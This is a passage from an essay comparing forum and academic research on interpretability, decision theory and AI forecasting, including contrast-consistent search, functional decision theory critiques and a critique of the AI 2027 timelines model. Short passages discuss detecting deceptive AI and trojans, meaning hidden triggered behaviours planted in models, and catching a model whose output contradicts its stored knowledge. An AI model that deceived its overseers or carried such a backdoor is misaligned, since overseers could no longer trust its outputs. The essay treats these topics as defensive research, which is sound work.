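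The most detailed item on his list concerns *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as web requests and Korean text. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, popularized the term in 2020, along with *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Casper equated both with *entanglement*, a term Yoshua Bengio and others had used since 2012 for representations that mix several underlying factors.

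Entanglement and superposition are slightly different. Suppose one neuron records the sum of an object's size and brightness, and another records the difference. The neurons are entangled, but adding and subtracting their outputs recovers both features exactly. With three features and two neurons, no combination of the outputs recovers every feature exactly. The best arrangement gives the features directions 120° apart, so reading off one feature also picks up −½ (the cosine of 120°) of each of the others. This interference causes little trouble only if the features rarely occur together. The superposition hypothesis includes claims about this interference that the word "entanglement" doesn't convey.

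Casper's better precedent is a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. They described the vector for such a word as a superposition of vectors for its senses, and recovered the senses with sparse coding. Both the vocabulary and the mathematics are close to those of Olah's group. Casper acknowledged that the group discussed related work much more thoroughly in a 2022 paper, so it had partly fixed the problem before he complained.

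A commenter asked whether any older paper had made the same points as Olah's group and run very similar experiments, and said that separate groups often use different names without harm. Casper replied that he minded the confusion and duplicated effort more than the missing citations. He added that the disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods that the safety community hadn't matched. As a more specific example, he cited 2022 work in which Anthropic researchers made neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete, but said little about earlier uses of such competition. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, had used a form of it.

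Another item is *contrast-consistent search*, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 for finding out from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. They give the model a question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations, assigns the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true. Training minimizes

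(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from settling on 50% for both. Casper preferred the name "contrastive probing" and objected to "unsupervised" because the method needs pairs in which one statement is true and the other false. But nobody has to label which is which, so the word is defensible. He called these objections nitpicks. His complaint that the paper didn't engage with the literature on probes is more serious, but the paper was accepted at ICLR, so forum publishing isn't to blame.

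Casper also called detecting deceptive AI almost the same technical problem as detecting *trojans*, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. A commenter reasonably objected that methods for finding trojans rely on a sharp change in behavior when the trigger appears, whereas a deceptive model might not behave very differently from an honest one. The comparison is more a suggestion to borrow methods than an example of reinvention, and Casper said that many safety researchers already understood the connection.

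Some readers disputed that reinvention is a fault. One argued that it is valuable because people don't absorb everything they read, and because working something out teaches them how to do it again. Casper accepted that a new framing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been in his examples. His list is stronger evidence of poor citation than of the results being old.

### Two communities studying language models

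Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), both academic language researchers, give the same account in *Mechanistic?*, which traces how two groups came to study the same models with much the same methods. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that influence an image classifier. His approach was new in computer vision, but when he and others turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already studying single neurons, training probes and intervening on activations.

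Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the kind of example that Transformer's report of academics' complaints lacked. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both rely on *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with one from another run. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a paper from that year. Two groups, including Geiger's, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

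The older literature could have spared the newcomers some arguments. Probes can detect information that the model never uses, and without proper controls, some had appeared to extract more from random word vectors than from trained ones. NLP researchers spent years developing better baselines and checking their findings with interventions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, more recent work with probes and sparse autoencoders inherits many of the same problems, and its critics have had to ask for the same checks. (A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features.)

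Much of their evidence for academics' frustration consists of tweets, which are better evidence that people were annoyed than that they were right. But Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, made a complaint that can be checked. He wrote that a prominent 2023 paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

The separation had causes on both sides. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, and some alignment researchers opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the other community existed, and the main NLP conferences had a preprint policy, since dropped, that discouraged the newcomers. The newcomers also added to earlier findings. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions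 in a text, and the work on induction heads then explained how pairs of them cooperate.

### A few weeks at Redwood

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who advised Redwood, gave a rare estimate of how much unfamiliarity with the literature set Redwood back. Redwood's first large project tried to train a language model never to continue a story by describing someone getting hurt. The team used *adversarial training*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail and developers then train the model on those inputs. Attackers could use any text, which made the model much harder to defend than if they could only make small changes to existing text.

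In 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood wrote that the project's failure was unsurprising after a decade of similar failures, and that a more thorough literature review would have saved time and money. Steinhardt disagreed about the choice of project, arguing that almost any ambitious failure looks obvious afterwards. He blamed the execution, especially the slow follow-up work, in which the team tried simpler versions for several months. Part of the delay came from not knowing the literature, because the team was stuck for a few weeks on something he called "isomorphic to a standard gradient hacking issue".

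Steinhardt didn't describe the problem further, and the term "gradient hacking" is ambiguous. In alignment writing, it usually means that a model manipulates its own training. Steinhardt may have meant *gradient masking*, a well-known problem in research on adversarial attacks, in which a defended model looks robust only because its gradients no longer help attackers find the inputs that break it.

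Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, accepted that the team had made important mistakes but denied that it had misunderstood the state of the field. He said the team had reviewed the literature at the start, including the papers the critics linked to, and had discussed the plan with experts. This is compatible with Steinhardt's account, because someone can survey a field and still fail to recognize one of its standard problems in a new form. Steinhardt thought, though he was not certain, that Redwood had come to care more about related work as a result. The critics later agreed that Redwood had chosen a worthwhile problem.

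Peer review hadn't supplied the missing knowledge. NeurIPS accepted the project's first paper, but Steinhardt recalled that the reviewers mostly liked its use of human judgment to define failure. Redwood cared more about defending against unrestricted attacks.

### From forum posts to academic papers

Ideas also moved from the forums into academic research. In 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong author, nostalgebraist, published the *logit lens*. A transformer language model processes text in layers, each of which adds to a running vector, and a final step turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that final step early. If *h*ₗ is the vector after layer *l* and W is the matrix that produces the scores, it computes

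softmax(W · norm(*h*ₗ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer *l*, and a researcher can watch the prediction take shape from one layer to the next.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the logit lens post alongside peer-reviewed work that uses the same kind of readout, including a 2024 ICLR paper that compares the predictions of different layers to make a model more factual. They class the logit lens as a type of probe whose design follows the model's own processing. Later researchers criticized it, like earlier probes, for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation. A related-work section might have warned readers of that weakness in 2020, but academics found and used the method without one.

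Nanda's best-known result comes from an August 2022 Alignment Forum post with Tom Lieberum about a small network trained to add numbers modulo a prime *p*, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by *p*. Such networks can show *grokking*, in which they first memorize the training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, get new ones right. Nanda and Lieberum worked out the algorithm the network used to produce the correct answers.

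The network treats addition as rotation, much as a clock turns 8 o'clock plus 7 hours into 3 o'clock. It represents the inputs *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/*p*, and combines them using

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right remainder. Adding up the scores from several values of *w* makes the right answer stand out clearly.

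To check this, Nanda and Lieberum removed the frequencies that the network supposedly relied on, and its errors rose sharply. Removing other frequencies at random had no effect. The conference version, *Progress measures for grokking*, appeared at ICLR in 2023 and added a section on related work and three more authors, including Chan and Steinhardt. Someone later tested the explanation with their own version of causal scrubbing and reported that it held up quite well. The informal post already contained the central finding, which formal publication placed in the literature and brought to a wider audience.

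### The two communities in 2025 and 2026

The two groups now write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared research agenda, and its authors include Geiger, Casper, Nanda and Garriga-Alonso. It was released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in TMLR that September. Geiger had already presented his methods to a safety audience in December 2023, when the nonprofit FAR.AI hosted his talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*. By July 2026 the connection was routine enough for *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), by a biostatistician at Vanderbilt, to cover causal abstraction and causal scrubbing in neighboring paragraphs on related work.

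In 2024, safety researchers were submitting more to the large machine learning conferences but, as Nanda conceded, still mostly avoided the specialist NLP venues. Researchers also disagree about method. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works with Geiger, wrote a rap song, *Methodological disaster zone*, about an imagined feud between advocates of sparse autoencoders and advocates of causal methods. In his notes, he remarks on how much hand-wringing interpretability researchers do about methods, beliefs and minor setbacks.

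Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that alignment researchers might one day lose interest in the field and take some of its funding with them. Shlegeris has said he wishes Redwood had never worked on interpretability. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has stayed in the field, but in July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely and now saw the work as one useful safety tool among many.

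## Philosophy: functional decision theory before academic referees

Functional decision theory developed on LessWrong. MIRI researchers submitted a paper on it to philosophy journals, and one referee later published his objections. Another philosopher then criticized the same paper on LessWrong, so readers can compare the two critiques.

Functional decision theory goes back to a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai and a 2010 manuscript by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares turned these ideas into a philosophy paper, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

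### Newcomb's problem and the new rule

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you face two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only the opaque one, or nothing if she expected you to take both. She is right 99% of the time, and she has already filled the boxes.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. People who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so CDT recommends taking both to gain an extra $1,000.

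Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs. The predictor has a model of that procedure in her head. Her prediction matches your choice for the same reason that two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither causes the other's answer. If your procedure outputs "one box", the opaque box is probably full, so FDT recommends taking only that box.

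FDT differs from EDT when a correlation doesn't depend on anyone's model of the agent. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT recommends against smoking because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion. Under FDT, as under CDT, you may as well smoke, because the lesion doesn't model your decision.

The theory gets stranger when the agent already knows what the predictor did. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 only from people she expects to pay, and refusing costs the victim $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents pay once they have the letter. An FDT agent refuses with the letter in hand, because agents who refuse rarely get such letters. If the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Above 0.1%, paying is cheaper and FDT recommends it. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011%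 as a rate at which the agent pays, evidently a slip for 0.11%.)

Dai's version, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), has the agent choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The agent judges policies by the probabilities it held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that also chooses policies.

### Older proposals

Philosophers had been defending similar ideas for decades. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with other cooperators, and then to act accordingly. Edward McClennen's 1990 book defended "resolute" agents, who stick to a good plan even when a later step looks bad in isolation. Christopher Meacham (2010) examined a theory on which you do whatever you would have wanted to commit to at the outset. Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 paper is subtitled "Why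 Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box".

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Spohn, Meacham and a 1994 article by Gauthier in one sentence of their overview, which lists ideas "reminiscent of FDT". They don't cite *Morals by Agreement*, and McClennen appears in their references only as an editor of somebody else's chapter. So they knew much of the older work, but they don't explain in that sentence how their theory differs from it, and elsewhere they call FDT "entirely new". The attempt to build a general rule on the output of a mathematical function, instead of on a disposition or an earlier commitment, does look new, but it is also the part they had not worked out.

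### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the paper had already been through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his main complaints in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory had struggled to gain acceptance in academic philosophy.

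He thought FDT's advice on blackmail was "insane". He argued that if paying $1 would save you from ruin, you should pay it, and that it doesn't help you that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed if you are already being blackmailed. But he didn't count this disagreement against publication, since published papers rarely convince him. He thought a paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims, and that this one met only the first standard.

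The most basic confusion was about what the agent should imagine. CDT asks what would happen if you took one box, while FDT asks what would happen if *FDT recommended* taking one box. Schwarz found that the paper often treated these as the same question. If you see that a box is empty and take it, we would ordinarily say that you get an empty box, but the paper's answer was that you would get a million. He suggested dropping such claims and supposing only that FDT has a certain output.

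That supposition is problematic because a function's output is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two lets you derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but called the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. That practice shows that people can be uncertain about mathematics, but not which other facts an agent should change when it imagines a different output.

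The authors also relied on a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility from axioms about preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubted that it applied, because it assumes that when you suppose an action, you are certain under that supposition that you perform it. But if you suppose that FDT refuses blackmail, probably no letter arrives, so you never refuse anything. If he is right, the authors misused a known result, as Omohundro did with Green's paper, and an expert who knew the theorem's conditions caught the error.

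Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and that the paper mentioned neither. He wanted the authors to explain the relationship. He also found their attacks on CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken", and complained that they ignored nearly all the detailed formulations of CDT. A reader of his blog added another precedent, a 1991 article in *Mind* by John Leslie. Leslie argued that you can ensure that your perfect clone throws a stone by throwing one yourself, and he applied the idea to Newcomb's problem.

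Other readers defended FDT. One pointed out that it recommends paying the $1 if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed, but said it still recommends against paying in some cases where the blackmailer is very reliable. They also argued about his example of someone who would be miserable as a parent, but whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz thought FDT would recommend having the child, because if it recommended otherwise, the person might never have been born. His critics replied that the father's choice must have been different, or that the story was impossible. Schwarz was willing to be corrected by a proper application of FDT, but nobody could settle the matter by calculation because the theory didn't specify how to do the calculation.

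The LessWrong post *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* called several of Schwarz's claims unfair or plain wrong. It responded to his examples but not to his list of unclear points in the paper, although Schwarz said that poor presentation was the main reason for the rejection.

### MacAskill's critique on LessWrong

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in September 2019, nearly two years after the FDT paper came out. In the critique's best-known example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take, while Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated you, predicted that you would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. According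 to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take Left.

FDT's defenders judge the choice from before anyone saw the boxes. People who would take Left find a bomb there only if the predictor errs, and everyone else pays $100. By that standard, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the best one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

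Several commenters replied that this principle also rules out paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she predicts that you will give her $1,000 once you reach town. In town you know that you are safe, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep the money, and a driver who can predict this leaves you to die. CDT's defenders can accept that result, but it shows that relying on the principle means assuming much of what the two sides disagree about.

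Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't said what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left for free. Anyone who really sees a bomb is then in the rare case where the predictor erred, and UDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does. UDT recommends Left only if the simulation sees a bomb too. The commenter granted that, in this second case, the objection holds for people who care more about themselves than about a simulated copy, since UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness.

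MacAskill also imagined a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running your decision procedure, so FDT recommends two boxes, and he thought this undercut the theory's original motivation. Most who replied thought two boxes was correct, since her prediction depends only on your nationality, which your choice can't change. His objection about discontinuity was weaker. He found it implausible that a tiny change in how closely something resembles a predictor could reverse FDT's advice, but any rule that picks the best option can switch abruptly when two options are nearly equal.

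MacAskill's hardest question was when two physical processes run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines do the same calculation if the sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". MacAskill argued that nothing in the machines themselves determines what the sign means, so what FDT recommends is also undetermined.

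Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied section by section and conceded a good deal. He agreed that the undefined suppositions were a big challenge, though he thought CDT and EDT would eventually face the same problem. He also gave a clearer standard of success than the paper had: the best policy has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill had objected that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but turned out to prefer hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski answered that "order whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "always order avocado", even by the original probabilities. That seems right, but MacAskill had reason to find it striking that the paper didn't mention this standard.

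### What the referee and the forum found

Schwarz and MacAskill agreed on two central faults. Nobody had said how to reason about a decision algorithm giving a different output, and the claim that FDT agents get more utility had no clear meaning. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be, because MacAskill had read Schwarz's post and linked to it for an argument about the first fault. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves listed both as open problems. They claimed that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but they explained in a footnote why they couldn't define fairness exactly. Someone could punish everyone who acts as one particular FDT agent would. That agent would always lose and others might win, even though the punishment depends only on behavior.

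Schwarz and MacAskill otherwise found mostly different faults. Schwarz objected to the use of Joyce's theorem, the descriptions of rival theories and the missing literature. MacAskill apologized for the lack of references in his own post and named none of the earlier theories that resemble FDT. He raised the question about identical procedures, which is not among Schwarz's published complaints. The forum did better than the journal at getting a defender to clarify the theory in public, but readers of MacAskill's post alone would not have learned about Gauthier or Fisher.

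### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

A leading journal did publish a companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MIRI announced the paper in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017), and Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, presented it at a philosophy workshop that May (Soares and Levinstein, 2017). The *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it by November 2019 (MIRI, *November 2019 Newsletter*, 2019) and published it in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

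The title refers to a problem in which Death tells you that he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting yours, and he is never wrong. If you expect to stay, CDT tells you to flee, and if you expect to flee, it tells you to stay. It settles only when the two options look equally good. With *p* as the probability that Death is in Damascus,

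1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 1,

so *p* = 0.5005. An agent who randomizes at these odds pays for the trip almost half the time and always dies, because Death predicts the random choice as well. FDT tells you to save the dollar.

This was a better case to bring to philosophers than Newcomb's problem, where many of them think taking both boxes is correct. An anonymized manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also avoids some of the faults Schwarz found in the other paper. It states FDT's supposition in terms of what the agent's algorithm outputs, discusses how Joyce and Frank Arntzenius developed CDT for unstable cases like this one, and names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier as sources of related ideas. It still leaves to future work an account of when algorithms are similar and a theory of impossible suppositions, so the journal published FDT without the latter theory, whose absence had worried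 Schwarz. The manuscript's abstract acknowledges that this theory is missing and says that CDT and EDT face "fatal counterexamples". The published abstract omits the acknowledgment and the word "fatal".

Academics have since treated FDT as one option among several. In his 2022 post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz put it in a family with Fisher's theory and the one Meacham had considered, which is roughly the comparison Schwarz had asked the authors to make. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, published in the refereed journal *Philosophers' Imprint*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) mention FDT and Meacham's theory, which he called "Cohesive Decision Theory", as agreeing with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

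Neither side has persuaded the other. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a forum post from July 2026, described an impasse and suggested that the two sides were answering different questions. It has 61 karma on LessWrong and 3 on the EA Forum, according to the links listed under MacAskill's post. A hostile post from June, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, has −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the EA Forum. Tone may explain some of the difference. Schwarz had told one of FDT's defenders that another reason for its poor reception among philosophers was "the hubris with which it is usually defended".

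### Demski's attempt to define a fair problem

Schwarz's 2022 post shows why the missing definition of fairness matters. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box if you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but FDT agents leave with $1,000 and CDT agents with $1,001,000. By Yudkowsky and Soares's informal standard this is unfair, because the payoff depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz saw no reason to call it less fair than the original, where the demon also rewards a disposition.

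In 2019 Demski admitted that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness even in a simple setting. He returned to the question in a paper for the 2025 proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference that published a reviewer's assessment with each accepted paper. The paper is mainly about whether an agent using UDT would want to keep using it. CDT fails this test, since a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself beforehand to take one box. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport had already proved some such results for UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025), but they needed strong assumptions.

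In the new paper, Demski divides the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment, and uses this division to state when a problem is fair. One condition concerns which messages an agent can send itself internally, because an agent that can give itself advice has less need to rewrite itself. He then proves that in certain fair problems, an agent using UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. He also gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

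In the reviewer's assessment, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He valued the paper for clarifying concepts, above all fairness, because philosophers otherwise tend to compare decision theories by tests that presuppose one side's answer. Herrmann may not share Demski's outlook, since a later forum post, *Coherent Care*, attributes to him the view, close to MacAskill's, that UDT gives a different answer because it addresses a different question.

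Herrmann also pointed out that Demski's framework does not distinguish between two copies of an agent that see different colors and one agent that might see either color. This suits theories like UDT and FDT, which see a choice as a single abstract decision made in many places. It suits CDT and EDT less well, so the definition is of limited help in deciding between the two camps.

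## Critical readers on the forum: three critiques of published claims

MacAskill and Thornley both used LessWrong to attack philosophical arguments that many of its readers accepted. Forum users have also criticized claims based on code and data, including two from papers accepted at ICLR. If forum readers are merely sympathetic, we would expect them to overlook faults whenever they like the conclusion, so it matters how welcome each claim was.

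### A probe for what a language model knows

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the method that Casper wanted to rename. A way to read a model's knowledge without labeled answers would be useful for questions that people can't answer, and for catching a model whose output contradicts its stored knowledge.

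The most obvious difference between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question is the answer word. Burns and colleagues remove this difference before they train the probe to give the two versions consistent probabilities. They rescale the "yes" and "no" activations separately so that both sets have the same average and spread.

They reported that the method often worked with very few pairs, sometimes only one. Simpler techniques, such as splitting the activations along their direction of greatest variation, also reached high accuracy. They took this as a sign that truth stands out as a feature inside the model.

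In 2023 the alignment researcher Fabien Roger published a forum analysis of what the method did and did not find. That December, Farquhar and colleagues set out to refute the original paper's main claims in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They pointed out that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the same consistency conditions.

A probe can get a perfect training score without providing any information about the right answers. For example, it could give the "yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 whenever the question contains the letter z, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities would always add up to one and the smaller would always be zero, so the score would be perfect. Any other yes-or-no property of the question would work equally well.

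A trained probe can pick up such a property only if the model's activations reflect it, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the method fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments and found that this method and other unsupervised ones picked up prominent features other than knowledge. This result also weakens the evidence from small samples, because if the method finds whatever feature stands out most, one pair may be enough to find it, whether or not that feature is truth.

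Reviewers at ICLR could have raised the point about consistency just by reading the formula. A follow-up paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), traces the problem to the assumption that knowledge must be the most prominent feature left once the difference between "yes" and "no" is gone. It tries to repair the method with a different normalization. The original method can still find features that stand out in paired statements, but deciding whether one of them is knowledge takes labels or some other check, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

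### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the story, and the group supported it with five research appendices and computer simulations. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the team's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and a YouTube video about the story drew millions of views.

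The most detailed public critique of the timelines model came after all this, on 19 June. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) went through the code and the accompanying explanation line by line. titotal, the pseudonymous writer whose introduction to the optimizer's curse Gelman had praised, is a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI. He had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading.

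The model forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. It uses *time horizons* measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters started from a time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and projected it forward until it reached the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. One of the two main forecasters put this level at a month and a half, and the other, Eli Lifland, put it at ten years.

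They gave a probability of roughly 40% to a "superexponential" curve. On this curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters described the curve in words, and titotal turned the description into an equation. The first *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years and nine months. After *t* months the time horizon is

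15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite at *t* = 45.

On this curve, the starting point barely changes how long it takes to reach ten working years (about 20,000 hours). A system that starts at 15 minutes gets there in 37 months. One that starts at 15 *nanoseconds*, and is 60 billion times less capable by this measure, gets there in 45 months. On an ordinary exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the second system would arrive more than 13 years after the first.

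A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, which draws many of its parameters at random. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The full simulation was therefore more sensitive to its starting point than this one curve, but a forecast that can still peak in 2026 from such a start depends little on the data.

As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a decent approximation over a short period, but he thought such an odd curve needed good evidence, and he found very little. The forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. But that would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. The forecasters also cited a recent speedup, based on few data points, and the possibility that time horizons might become infinite,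 which they didn't fully endorse. Their best argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That is plausible, but nobody had measured it, and it doesn't explain why each doubling should be exactly 10% quicker, a figure the original simulations treated as certain.

He also checked the model by running it back to 2022. Whichever curve it uses, the model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so even its "exponential" option grows faster than an exponential. The equations implied that research was moving about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated the gain from AI tools at between 3% and 30%.

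The forecasters preferred a second method, which begins by estimating when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. They showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgment. titotal at first called the write-up's account of this a falsehood. He apologized for the word after noticing that a table in the write-up listed the chosen dates, but he still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

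He had a stronger case about a chart that Alexander and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had shared to illustrate AI 2027's prediction. The timelines model hadn't produced the chart, and its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. Lifland compared the chart with actual simulation runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

Choosing any curve from eleven data points is a more general problem. titotal fitted his own curve to METR's data, with as many adjustable parameters as the superexponential one, and the two matched the past data almost equally well. By 2030, the superexponential curve reaches infinity, while his gives a time horizon of a few months.

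### What AI 2027's authors changed

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, then replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct the chart and clarify the write-up. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and called their model the best available. They argued that estimating important factors by judgment was better than leaving them out for lack of data. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median forecast, but later edited the comment to say that changes made in response plausibly would.

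Lifland was right about one technical point. titotal had shown that an unrestricted fit to the RE-Bench scores levels off almost immediately, at about 0.5. But reference solutions already score 1.0, so it makes sense to impose a higher ceiling. (He had offered the fit to show that the data can't determine the ceiling, and he didn't believe it either.)

Lifland had already put a revised model online on 8 June, without announcing it, when the critique came out. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. The published critique didn't cause those later dates, though titotal had been writing to the team about errors for weeks.

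The revision replaced the fixed 10% with a range, but it also raised the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential to about 90%. Lifland's reason was that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from 1-day tasks to 10-day tasks. In response, titotal calculated that on the original curve, AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. He asked what could improve so much in that time, since help from AI researchers is a separate part of the model. This doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and he offered no date of his own.

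Forum readers treated the critique of AI 2027 as a serious contribution, and the EA Forum copy received 286 karma, even though AI 2027 came from people well known on the forums and matched what many readers there already feared. AI 2027 reportedly had hundreds of reviewers before publication, though some saw only parts of the text, and the strange curve was still there when it was published. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had run the simulation and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange the curve was. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomes the critique's substance, but objects to the word "bad" in its title and to how closely the critic wanted every curve to match past data.

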